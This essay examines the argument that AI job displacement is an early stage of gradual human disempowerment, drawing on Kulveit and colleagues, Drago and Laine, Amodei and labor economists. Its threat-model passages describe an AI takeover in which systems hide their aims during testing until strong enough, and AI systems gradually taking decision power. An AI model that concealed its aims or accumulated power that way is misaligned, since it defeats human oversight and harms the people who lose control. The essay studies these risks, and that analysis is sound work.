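# The argument that links job displacement to gradual human disempowerment

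## Two fears about AI and the argument that joins them

Some AI safety advocates, people who work to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm on a very large scale, hold that when workers lose their jobs and economic leverage to AI, this is an early stage of humanity losing control over its future. This claim is the leverage argument. Economic leverage is the power workers have to get concessions because others need their work. They use it most plainly when they strike.

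The argument brings together two groups with mostly separate histories. Unions and their allies worry about what employers do with AI. Researchers and campaigners on catastrophic risk worry about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems at a given time, and about people losing the ability to direct or stop them.

### The labor concern

Job displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or hiring because machines do the work instead. The economists Autor and Johnson cite a 2024 survey in which 52 percent of US workers were worried about AI's effect on their jobs. Among those who already used AI at work, 42 percent expected it to reduce their future opportunities, compared with 30 percent of non-users. Unfamiliarity with AI therefore does not fully explain the worry, though users may also hold the more exposed jobs. Brookings averaged several polls and found that about three-quarters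 of adults fear job losses from AI.

People can also keep their jobs but lose ground on pay. The Economic Policy Institute, a labor-aligned think tank, argues that technology by itself does little to change how workers and owners divide growth. Employers with too much power over wages use new technology to claim more of what the firm produces.

Workers also face surveillance. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* describes an Amazon worker who felt like "a robot" under oversight so intense that he quit. He came back because he could not find another job, which illustrates how little leverage a worker has when he needs his employer more than it needs him.

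Workers also want a say in how employers use AI. Marty Manley, a former union organizer and US assistant secretary of labor, writes for American Compass that frontline workers rarely influence the design or rollout of new tools and see little of the gains. He notes that unions represent fewer than 6 percent of US private-sector workers, whereas union density peaked at about 35 percent in 1954. The British think tank IPPR wants laws requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and consult staff about it, as well as new bargaining rights and board seats for workers. None of these complaints depends on AI becoming much more capable than it is now.

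### The catastrophic-risk concern

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. Grey and Segerie (2025) separate catastrophic from existential risk in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Their examples of catastrophic risk include mass unemployment that destabilizes whole economies.

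People could lose control in an abrupt takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human aims quickly seize power. In the usual version, the systems hide their own aims during testing and act once they are strong enough to win. This scenario does not involve workers' bargaining power.

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without a sudden seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea. In its account, each AI system may do exactly what its users ask, and the harm comes from the combined effect of many handovers to AI, each of which looked sensible to whoever made it. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours considers the problem potentially very important but is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are (80,000 Hours, *Gradual disempowerment*).

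### Why advocates want to join them

Part of the reason is that the AI safety movement is small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a March 2026 protest against the AI race outside the San Francisco office of Anthropic, an AI developer, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The same article cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which existential risk came last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group. Job loss ranks relatively high. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and political influence unless it allies with other constituencies.

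Workers may also have better reasons for caution than their managers. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* points out that a company that deploys powerful AI gets much of the benefit, while everyone bears the risk. An employee without stock options might miss a raise if progress slows, but could lose their job if it is fast.

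Some advocates also think that the two concerns overlap in substance. The position paper *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* criticizes the safety field for focusing too narrowly and overlooking AI's effects on work. The Transformer article goes further and calls loss of control and gradual disempowerment "natural extensions" of power concentration and job displacement. New Savanna's *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse [We aren't ready]* (2026) quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, who reports that after years of warnings about rogue AI, people in Silicon Valley have begun to fear that many ordinary people will lose their economic leverage.

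Not everyone in the safety field wants the alliance. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, Leicht sees a dilemma for safety advocates in the arrival of AI agents on the labor market, and he told Transformer that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns may end up dropping existential risk. Separately, an argument can be excellent for building a coalition and still be false, so whether the link is real has to be settled apart from whether it is useful.

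### What leverage is worth: an illustration

Suppose a worker produces $120,000 worth of output a year and earns $70,000. If nobody else can do the job, the employer would pay up to $120,000 a year rather than lose the worker. If the worker walked out, the employer would lose the $50,000 a year it makes on the job.

Now a vendor offers an AI system that does the same work for $90,000. The system costs more than the worker, so the employer has no reason to dismiss anyone. But the wage ceiling has dropped to $90,000, because the employer would buy the system rather than pay more than that. A walkout now costs the employer only $20,000, the difference between the $50,000 it makes with the worker and the $30,000 it would make with the system. If the system's price falls to $30,000, the ceiling falls to $30,000 too, and the employer gains $40,000 when the worker leaves.

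Suppose the worker's next-best option is worth $20,000 a year, and the two sides always agree on pay halfway between that floor and the ceiling.

| Yearly cost of the AI system | Most the employer will pay | Employer's loss if a worker on $70,000 walks out | Pay if the two sides split the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None available | $120,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| $90,000 | $90,000 | $20,000 | $55,000 |
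| $30,000 | $30,000 | None (a gain of $40,000) | $25,000 |

In the middle row nobody has lost a job, and the worker's bargain is worth $15,000 a year less.

Some evidence supports this mechanism. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, combined US survey data on wages with an index of how automatable each job is. He found that the threat of automation lowers wages even where employers have not adopted the technology. The effect is larger where unions are stronger, perhaps because union members earn more above the wage floor and so have more to lose. The study is an unpublished working paper that predates the current generation of AI, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is today. Leduc and Liu (2024) include a similar threat in a model of the business cycle, where it weakens workers' bargaining power and dampens wage adjustments.

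*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers the limiting case, in which wages fall toward the cost of AI. Firms then lose their reason to automate, but workers who keep their jobs earn little more than it would cost to replace them with AI, and layoff counts don't measure this drop in pay.

The example assumes that AI does the whole job. If it does nine-tenths, the worker can do ten times as much of the remaining tenth, and pay may well rise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes that pattern in the history of farming, but in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* he bets "pretty strongly" against a repeat. He expects AI to match people across most cognitive work, including the new jobs that would otherwise absorb displaced workers.

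*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. In this model, a worker's pay cannot exceed the value of the computing power needed to reproduce the work. Because that computing power has other valuable uses, average wages end up higher than before. The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, still tends to zero because computing power grows faster than the workforce. On Restrepo's high estimate for the human brain, all the world's people together perform about 10^28 operations per second. He cites a possible long-run figure of 10^54 for computers.

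In this model, people grow richer while mattering less to the economy. The leverage argument is about their declining economic importance, so good wage figures alone would not refute it.

### The leverage argument in five steps

In Grey and Segerie's short version of the argument, people who lose economic leverage also lose political and social influence. The full argument has five steps, and different evidence bears on each.

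1. AI substitutes for labor. It takes over whole jobs, or enough of them that employers can do without most people's work. Employment and wage data test this step. They also bear on timing, since job loss has to come before loss of control if it is to be an early stage of it.

2. Workers lose bargaining power. As the substitute gets cheaper, a threat to quit or strike costs the employer less. The rival view is that workers are losing power now because of employers' choices and weak labor law, and that machines are only the instrument. What unions have managed to win over AI, and what employers have refused, is direct evidence here. The TUC's *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now*, from Britain's union federation, makes the case that this step has not yet happened.

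3. Political influence falls with it. Amodei writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the population being necessary to run the economy. That is a claim about why ordinary people have political power at all, and it stands or falls on history: did they win it because rulers needed their work, and have they kept it where rulers did not?

4. Institutions stop serving people. Governments and firms that no longer depend on a healthy, educated and cooperative population spend less on having one. The usual comparison is the rentier state, a state that lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxes on its people's work. Drago and Laine's name for the AI version is the intelligence curse. The record of oil states is the test, including those that have treated their citizens well.

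5. The loss becomes irreversible. People no longer have the means to take back what they gave up. Those who regard job loss and loss of control as separate problems direct their doubts here. They can accept a good deal of the first four steps and still deny that a bad labor market ends in permanent loss of human control.

The argument requires all five steps to be true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it (another invented figure), the chance of all five being true would be about 33 percent. At 60 percent each, it would be under 8 percent. The total probability of losing control to AI would also have to include an abrupt takeover, which requires none of the five steps.

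If the argument fails, it matters which step fails. If step 3 is the one that fails, job displacement would still be a serious problem for workers but a poor guide to catastrophic risk. A campaign that presented the two as one problem would then misrepresent at least one of them.

### Who ends up with the power

"Disempowerment" covers three different endings, and people who agree on the word may not agree on which one they fear.

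Power can go to employers. The Economic Policy Institute has this outcome in mind, and its remedy is policy that strengthens workers in wage bargaining generally, with very little specific to AI. Workers would be worse off, but they would still vote, and a willing government could reverse much of the loss.

One possible outcome is concentration of power, in which a small group of people, such as the owners of AI companies or the leaders of a government, ends up in control. Humans remain in charge, but very few of them. Amodei distinguishes between governments subduing citizens by force and a wealthy few controlling policy through their influence. He estimates that John D. Rockefeller's fortune in the Gilded Age was about 2 percent of US GDP, which would be about $600 billion today, and that Elon Musk has already passed that with roughly $700 billion.

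Power can also go to AI systems, so that even the owners and officials no longer direct events. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with this outcome. Losing leverage in the labor market does not by itself cause it, because someone who lives off shares in an AI company has no wage to lose. The argument also needs the premise that the people at the top hand their decisions to AI because rivals who do so outcompete them. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a corporate board that tries to change course against its AI's advice and sees the share price plummet, because the AI had the better strategy.

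The remedies therefore differ. A seat on the board gives workers some power against an employer, but much less if the board is following advice it can no longer judge.

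## The view that losing economic leverage is the first stage of losing control

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do because these institutions need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so people have influence even where nobody meant to give them any. AI could end that need, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that people would then lose much of their influence.

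They released the paper in January 2025. That July they brought an eleven-page version to the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading AI conference, as *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). As the title suggests, it argues for a view and doesn't report an experiment. The longer paper makes six core claims:

1. Economies, governments and similar large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
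2. People keep these systems in line in two ways: through deliberate acts such as voting, and simply by being the ones who do the work and the thinking.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Some of these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
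5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company can turn money into political influence, for instance, and use the influence to make more money.
6. If several systems go wrong together, people could end up unable to command resources or affect events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. The authors count that as an existential catastrophe.

### Two kinds of influence

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. People exert some influence explicitly, by voting, boycotting companies, going on strike, or refusing to work in an industry they find repugnant. The rest is implicit, and the authors think it matters more. For example, a customer can buy coffee because farmers, logistics workers and baristas all work for reasons of their own, and because her own work has earned her the money. None of them has to care about her. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP,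 and labor's share has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people.

If AI does the work, most of the money stops going to workers, and firms produce for whoever receives it instead. People's explicit influence also weakens, because strikes lose their force and an industry that many people refuse to join could staff itself with AI. People would still have their votes, but governments carry out decisions through officials, police officers and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. AI systems in those posts might never refuse.

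Kulveit and colleagues say that implicit influence is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That is plausible, but the lack of an example also makes the claim hard to test. Oil states are the closest comparison, and even they need people to staff their ministries and security forces.

### Why people would hand over control anyway

In this account, people can lose control without anyone intending it. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that let AI make decisions faster. AI is also easier to expand than a workforce, because a company can copy a trained system instead of waiting years for a person to be trained. Regulation also favors AI, because employers must deal with minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions for their workers, while few equivalent costs apply to AI systems.

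The authors also describe "anticipatory disinvestment". When a task looks likely to be automated, students have less reason to learn it and firms have less reason to train people in it. Skilled people then become scarcer, which strengthens the case for automating the task. Workers could therefore end up worse off before AI can do their work, because of a forecast that might be wrong. Arnoud similarly found that the threat of automation lowered wages even when firms did not adopt it.

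Pay might also rise before it falls. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple projection, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks to zero over a fixed period. In this projection, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that's right, healthy wages today are weak evidence against the argument, and testing it in time to act would require evidence other than falling wages.

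Economic disempowerment comes in two degrees. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer, through shares they own or payments from the state, but they direct less and less of what the economy does. GDP might look excellent, but a growing part of it would go into things like vast computing facilities running calculations that serve no human purpose.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, though entertainment might still be nearly free. AI-run businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Markets could stop supplying goods that only people want, because people would account for so little of the spending.

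The first condition does not by itself lead to the second, since a population with a modest share of an enormous economy can still buy food. Property rights or state payments would also have to fail, or prices of basic resources would have to rise faster than people's incomes. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Korinek and Stiglitz on the possibility that people would become too weak to defend their property. They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal estimate is a 50 percent chance of extinction through a gradual handover, on top of the other risks he sees from AI. Kulveit and colleagues don't give a probability of their own.

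### Culture, the state and the feedback between them

Much of the paper has little to do with jobs. In the chapter on culture, the authors treat ideas and customs as things that spread from person to person. An ideology can badly harm its followers, but one that ruins them tends to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and consume culture would remove this limit, because an idea could then spread without a healthy human community.

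The paper's early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now behave the same way after a few lines of prompting. The paper acknowledges that the harm was small, but presents Sydney as a cultural pattern that survives because machines reproduce it easily.

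People could lose influence over culture even if they all kept their jobs, and they might not notice. The paper cites the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever, though the peoples themselves have little influence in the states around them.

The state depends on its citizens for tax revenue, for its security forces and for the people who write and apply the law. Of these, tax revenue is tied most directly to job displacement. A government also cannot treat its soldiers, or the communities they come from, too badly without risking a coup or a refusal to obey. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove that risk and might let a government stop a protest before it grows. In the courts and legislatures, AI could produce law so complicated that citizens need another AI to understand it.

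One objection is that these systems keep each other in check, since governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same connections can also do damage. For example, the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape policy and attitudes to smoking.

They add that fixing the problem in one area can move it to another. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people are no longer poor, but they rely on the government for money and it no longer depends on them. The state has, in their words, "gained economic leverage over humans". Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. I think this is the best part of the paper for anyone who assumes that redistribution alone would solve the problem.

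Kulveit and colleagues allow the economy, culture and the state to go wrong at different speeds, and problems in any of them could spread to the others, so job loss doesn't have to come first. The idea that displacement is the first stage comes more from Drago and Laine.

### From hiring freezes to the intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) begin their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* with a hypothetical large white-collar firm in 2030. A new AI system does any junior employee's task 20 percent faster and 10 percent better, for $10,000 a year. Most firms would hire fewer people rather than fire their junior staff immediately, because the system still has glitches and mass layoffs look bad.

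As the systems improve, firms stop entry-level hiring and then begin layoffs, perhaps prompted by a recession or a bad quarter. The cuts move upward until only the top executives remain. Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement". They expect it to be uneven, and they list regulation, skeptical managers and union pressure among the things that could slow it.

Workers have less leverage to resist displacement when it starts with reduced hiring. People a firm never hired cannot strike against it, and its current employees may not yet see their own jobs as threatened. By the time layoffs reach them, there are fewer colleagues left to organize.

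Drago and Laine also think that AI closes the main route by which outsiders gain power. At present, talent is surprisingly hard to buy because investors struggle to recognize it, it is scarce, and the best people often care about something other than pay. A talented newcomer can therefore beat a rich incumbent. AI systems can be copied and have no competing motives, so whoever has the most capital can buy the most ability. Drago and Laine expect existing inequalities to become harder to reverse. They doubt that voters would undo them, citing *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes large past reductions in inequality to war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics.

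Drago and Laine compare AI to oil in oil states. They argue that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or by revolt. Oil income weakens the first reason. They treat Norway, which had a strong democracy before it found oil, as an exception. They think AI would be worse than oil in two ways. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army. Oil also runs out, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to prepare the population for other work.

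Some jobs may survive because customers want a person to do them. Parents, for example, will probably still prefer human teachers. Drago and Laine accept this but ask who would pay for the school. If the pupils will never earn taxable wages, a government that cares about revenue has no financial reason to educate them, even if their parents want it to.

They call the result a broken social contract. Until now, rulers have needed productive citizens, so they have provided schools, courts and a degree of freedom, and citizens have used these to demand more. With AI, a government or company could get income and security without most of the population.

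The authors consider three possible solutions and find each inadequate. Material abundance would reduce the harm, but greed and rivalry between states have no natural limit. A single benevolent power could end the competition, but nobody could correct it if it became corrupt. Better coordination technology might help, but they expect it to arrive after AI has started replacing workers.

### What changes in a government's budget

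Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average revenue of countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, in 2022. By comparison, Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75 percent. They suggest that the intelligence curse is taking hold when governments' revenue starts to look like that of the oil states.

A made-up budget shows why. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, partly from taxes on people's wages and spending and partly from taxes on company profits, which come increasingly from AI. It can spend $10 billion a year either on better schools, which would raise people's wages and spending, and the tax on them, by 15 percent, or on power plants for data centers, which would do the same for profits and the tax on them. Every row of the table starts with $100 billion in total revenue, and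 only the split between the two tax sources differs.

| Tax from people | Tax from profits | Treasury's net result from schools | Treasury's net result from power plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $88 billion | $12 billion | Gains $3.2 billion | Loses $8.2 billion |
| $70 billion | $30 billion | Gains $0.5 billion | Loses $5.5 billion |
| $25 billion | $75 billion | Loses $6.25 billion | Gains $1.25 billion |

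In the first row, the schools bring in an extra $13.2 billion and pay for themselves. In the last row, they bring in only $3.75 billion, which does not cover their cost. The finance minister may care about children equally in both cases, but in the last row she has to justify the schools as a net expense.

A general strike loses force in the same way. A month-long strike costs the treasury about $8.3 billion in the first row, where all work and business stops, and about $2.1 billion in the last row, where the AI companies keep running.

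However, the result depends on people paying less tax than before, and AI's share of revenue doesn't show whether they do. Suppose people keep paying $88 billion while taxes on AI profits grow to $264 billion. AI again provides 75 percent of revenue, but the schools still earn the treasury $3.2 billion, so it has as much reason to build them as before. The power plants now earn it $29.6 billion, and a government that can afford both would build both. The schools lose out only if the two projects compete for something scarce, such as land, energy or ministers' attention. Restrepo's model, where wages hold up while the labor share shrinks toward zero, is closer to this case. Drago and Laine's warning sign could therefore appear in a country where the incentive to educate people is intact.

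The example also leaves out votes, which are half of Drago and Laine's account of why governments care about citizens. An elected government might fund the schools at a loss because parents demand it. The curse therefore requires people's political power to weaken along with their value to the treasury.

### AI systems or a few people

Both accounts describe people losing influence because institutions stop needing them, but they differ on who gains it. Drago and Laine mainly fear that a small human elite will. In one of their scenarios, a person is important because an uncle was on the technical staff at OpenAI, and in a worse one, AI trillionaires hold almost unchecked power. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this danger but say that much of the power may pass to AI systems, because these systems would work at a speed and scale that no owner could oversee.

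Drago and Laine disagree most sharply with Kulveit and colleagues about capital ownership. Drago and Laine believe that whoever holds significant capital when AI replaces labor will keep a permanent advantage. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who argues that ownership doesn't preserve power through a period of very fast growth. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. If Millidge is right, today's shareholders could lose power after workers do.

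Drago and Laine partly share this view. In the last stage of pyramid replacement, which they consider the most speculative, a company's board decides that AI would run the firm better than its chief executive. They also write that human control of the powerful organizations is likely "at least for a while", and their worst case is slow extinction as AI power wins out over human prosperity. So a concentration of power among a few people could be a stage on the way to losing control to AI, or the process could stop there.

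Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely. They would build systems that make workers more capable instead of replacing them, and later give each person an AI that serves that person's interests. They would also strengthen democratic institutions and protect the world against AI catastrophes, so that governments have less excuse to centralize control. Their proposals draw on the idea that societies can choose which technologies to develop first, which they take from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. They expect steering technology to work better than appealing to the powerful, because incentives follow from technology.

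Kulveit and colleagues put more emphasis on limits. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to subsidize human participation. They also want governments to track AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. They too like the idea of AI delegates that represent individuals. But giving everyone a capable AI does more against an oligarchy than against a general drift toward letting AI decide, because people who each defer to their own system keep little of the power it gives them.

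Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the measures they list have weaknesses. Limits on AI reduce profits, so companies will try to get around them, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind one that doesn't. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They mention collective bargaining only in passing, among tools that might be worth investing in.

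### How the claim became advocacy

In the same month as Kulveit and colleagues, the economist Carvalho (2025) considered a similar danger in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, which is that human-level AI could concentrate the global economy and break democratic institutions. He called this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, but campaigners have dropped that qualification.

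*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, opens by describing two possible paths. One is a "race to replace", in which AI takes over from people as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decision-making roles. The preamble describes this as "concentrating ever more power in unaccountable institutions and their machines". That wording covers both rule by a few people and rule by AI, so a signatory could be worried about either.

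The published text lists no authors. Its signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. About 900 other people and 313 organizations also signed. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the main US union federation, added its own statement.

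The drafters don't make the full leverage argument. They list the loss of jobs alongside the loss of decision-making roles without claiming that one causes the other, and they never mention workers' bargaining power. The causal claim is the part of the argument that a coalition text like this one can most easily leave out. In two of the 33 principles, the drafters call for AI's benefits to be shared broadly and for democratic support before AI transforms work, but neither principle would protect a job or a right to strike. In others, they call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it, and for avoiding any irreversible loss of human agency. The headline results of the accompanying poll of 1,004 likely voters cover human control, children, legal liability and superintelligence, but not employment.

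One practical response to the shared concern is "collective bargaining for information", which the newsletter Data Leverage promotes. People would negotiate together over the information that AI companies use. The newsletter's author hopes this could unite people who fear near-term economic harm with people who worry about AI safety. Bargaining would also give people something to withhold other than their labor, for as long as AI companies need what they know.

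AI executives have made the causal claim much more directly. Writing for American Compass, Manley quotes the unnamed head of a leading AI company, who warned that job losses from AI would deprive most people of their economic leverage, which "breaks democracy and leads to severe concentration of power". In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick quotes "a certain AI CEO" making much the same claim, that democracy's balance of power is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value".

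The most likely candidate in both cases is Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose January 2026 essay makes the same point about democracy in different words. He had also been warning loudly about jobs since at least May 2025, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his fears of a white-collar "bloodbath". But the identification remains a guess, because similar views don't prove who said what.

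Amodei's version is narrower than the one Kulveit and colleagues defend. His January essay first covers AI systems that go wrong and people who use AI to seize power, then turns to economics on the assumption that those dangers have been solved. His two economic worries are job displacement and the concentration of economic power. In his account, job losses therefore lead to rule by too few people, while losing control to AI is a separate danger with separate causes. He does share one mechanism outside the economy with Kulveit and colleagues. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and AI could remove that need.

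Amodei also counts AI companies among the possible culprits, ranking them below the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centers. Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that Amodei is uneasy about the "overnight" and accidental concentration of power in his industry. He sells the product he is warning about, and his warnings also advertise its power. That's a reason to check the argument independently, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

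His remedies fit the argument less well than his diagnosis does. In a passage of the January essay that the blog cyanbane reproduces, he says that those at the front of the AI boom should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power. This relies on the goodwill of the powerful, which Drago and Laine say nobody should count on.

In June 2026, Amodei turned to legislation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he complains that political institutions move far too slowly to keep up with the technology. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026), he proposed incentives for companies to retain employees. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, he would add a universal basic income, funded by taxing AI companies or raising the capital gains tax. Semafor reports that he also called for a new US regulator for frontier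 AI.

A basic income would replace lost wages but not lost leverage, because recipients would have nothing to withhold and the government would draw its revenue from AI companies, as in the last row of the budget above. Retention incentives have a similar flaw, since an employer who keeps someone mainly for the subsidy loses little else when that person walks out. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), also from June, comes closer to addressing this problem. The company concedes that if AI becomes a general substitute for labor, retraining and help with finding jobs may not restore full employment, and policymakers would then have to consider the pace of AI's rollout. Slowing the rollout would preserve workers' leverage at least for a time, because employers would still need them.

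## The view that workers are losing power now, to employers rather than to machines

Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, expect workers to lose their leverage once machines can do their work. Many labor researchers think employers and governments took much of that leverage from American workers decades ago, and that AI gives employers new tools for taking more.

### Four decades of lost bargaining power

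The case begins with the gap between pay and productivity, which is the income that an average hour of work generates. In a 2021 paper for the Economic Policy Institute, Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens found that US productivity grew 43 percentage points more between 1979 and 2017 than the hourly compensation of the median worker, who is in the middle of the pay scale. The median worker received $23.15 an hour in 2017, in 2019 dollars, and would have received $33.10 if compensation had kept up with productivity.

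Mishel and Bivens attribute 55 percent of the gap to unemployment that policymakers let run higher than necessary, weaker collective bargaining, and globalization on terms that protected profits but not wages. Another 20 percent comes from narrower changes, such as contracts that forbid people to leave for a competitor. The remaining quarter is unexplained, though Mishel and Bivens suspect factors they could not measure, such as employers withholding wages they owe. Automation could in principle account for some of it, but when they looked at the data on automation directly, they found that it had not held down median wages in at least 25 years.

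The decline of unions is central to this account, partly because unions raise pay even at nonunion firms. Mishel reports in *The enormous impact of eroded collective bargaining on wages* that the share of workers with a union contract fell from 27.0 percent in 1979 to 11.6 percent in 2019. According to research cited by the Economic Policy Institute, nonunion men in the private sector would have earned 5 percent more in 2013 if union membership there had stayed at its 1979 level.

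*Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Bivens and Zipperer, 2024) points out that economists who blame technology rather than employers usually assume a competitive labor market. In that model, supply and demand set a single wage for each kind of work, so a falling wage must mean that employers want less of that work or more people are offering to do it. But changing jobs is difficult, and employers can take advantage of that. The same job can then pay anything within a range, and laws and unions help determine where in the range it falls. Bivens and Zipperer think a model that allows for this fits better. It explains, for example, why large increases in the minimum wage often have no significant effect on employment.

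They also point out that the internet spread through the economy in the late 1990s while unemployment was low and most workers got healthy raises. After 2000, employment among people who had finished high school but not college fell steeply in the United States but not in other rich countries, which adopted the same technologies.

This is good evidence that policy shaped how past technologies affected workers, but much weaker evidence about a technology that might do most jobs, including newly created ones. Bivens and Zipperer concede that AI could be the technology that finally harms most workers, though they saw no sign of this in March 2024.

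### AI as a tool of management

Annette Bernhardt, director of the Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley, worries less about AI taking jobs than about workplace algorithms treating people like machines, according to The Markup's *Fearing AI Will Take Their Jobs, Workers Plan a Long Battle*. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, describes workplace surveillance as "the old boss with new tools".

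Surveillance can lower pay without replacing anyone. Bivens and Zipperer use a 1985 model by the economist Samuel Bowles, in which employers can get people to work hard either by watching them closely enough to catch slacking or by paying them enough that losing the job hurts. Suppose slacking is worth $50 to a worker each week and the boss has a 1 percent chance of noticing. The risk of dismissal then deters slacking only if the job is worth at least $5,000 more to the worker than their next-best option. If tracking software raises the chance to 10 percent, a $500 advantage is enough, so the employer can pay less even if output doesn't rise.

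Long-haul trucking shows how the same device can serve employers or workers. Companies first installed "black boxes" in trucks to check that drivers were getting the rest that safety rules require. Employers now value them as a way to pay drivers only for time spent moving cargo. The boxes could just as easily be used to prove that a driver waited nine hours at a port, and Bivens and Zipperer attribute the lack of pay for that time to employers' power. They imagine that if the boxes had appeared in the 1950s, when the Teamsters union was much stronger, the union would have blocked their use against drivers.

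Some companies go further and let an algorithm set each worker's pay. Popular Information's *How companies are using AI to pay workers as little as possible* cites 2023 research by the legal scholar Veena Dubal, who found that ride-hailing and delivery algorithms may offer less to workers who are more likely to accept. Uber disputed her findings. Oxford researchers found that 82 percent of Uber's longer-serving drivers earned less per hour than before the company introduced dynamic pay.

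Employers also use software to schedule shifts, flag slow workers and dismiss people. Commonplace's *Breaking AI's Black Box* gives the example of a delivery driver who learns from a screen that the company has deactivated him, with no human to call. Workers may not know about the monitoring. Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) describes an AFL-CIO survey in which only 7 percent said their employers had disclosed it.

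Surveillance can also stop workers from organizing. US law forbids employers from spying on employees to suppress a union, but Steffens told a House committee that the penalty can be as light as posting a notice admitting the violation.

AI can also deskill a job, making it require less skill than before. Cantwell-Corn, in *Building a pro-worker AI innovation strategy*, relays the warning that deskilled workers may be able to command less. If software turns a job that takes two years to learn into one that takes two weeks, an employer can train other people to replace strikers in two weeks, which leaves the workers with less leverage. Workers can therefore lose bargaining power, the second step of the leverage argument, without the first step, in which AI substitutes for labor.

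### The objection to talk of inevitability

Bivens and Zipperer call technology a "convenient alibi" for the people whose policies actually held wages down. They claim that even a complete ban on AI progress would do nothing to improve workers' lot, which directly challenges anyone who hopes to recruit unions to support an AI pause.

They illustrate the danger with an episode from the mid-2010s, when many employers used software that automatically rejected applicants who had been out of work for six months. Some policymakers wanted to ban the practice. But there were more job seekers than jobs, so a ban would have helped one unemployed person at the expense of another. More public spending or lower interest rates would have created jobs for both. Celine McNicholas of the Economic Policy Institute similarly argues that exploitative employers benefit when policymakers focus on AI and neglect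 broader labor reform.

Lowell Peterson objects to both the tone and the diagnosis of the leverage argument. In *Bargaining to Save Our Jobs from Artificial Intelligence*, published in Common Dreams, he calls the belief that mass job destruction is inevitable "defeatism", and close to the views of "pure doomers" who think it may be too late to save humanity. He argues that workers can bargain over AI because companies choose what to develop and employers choose what to deploy.

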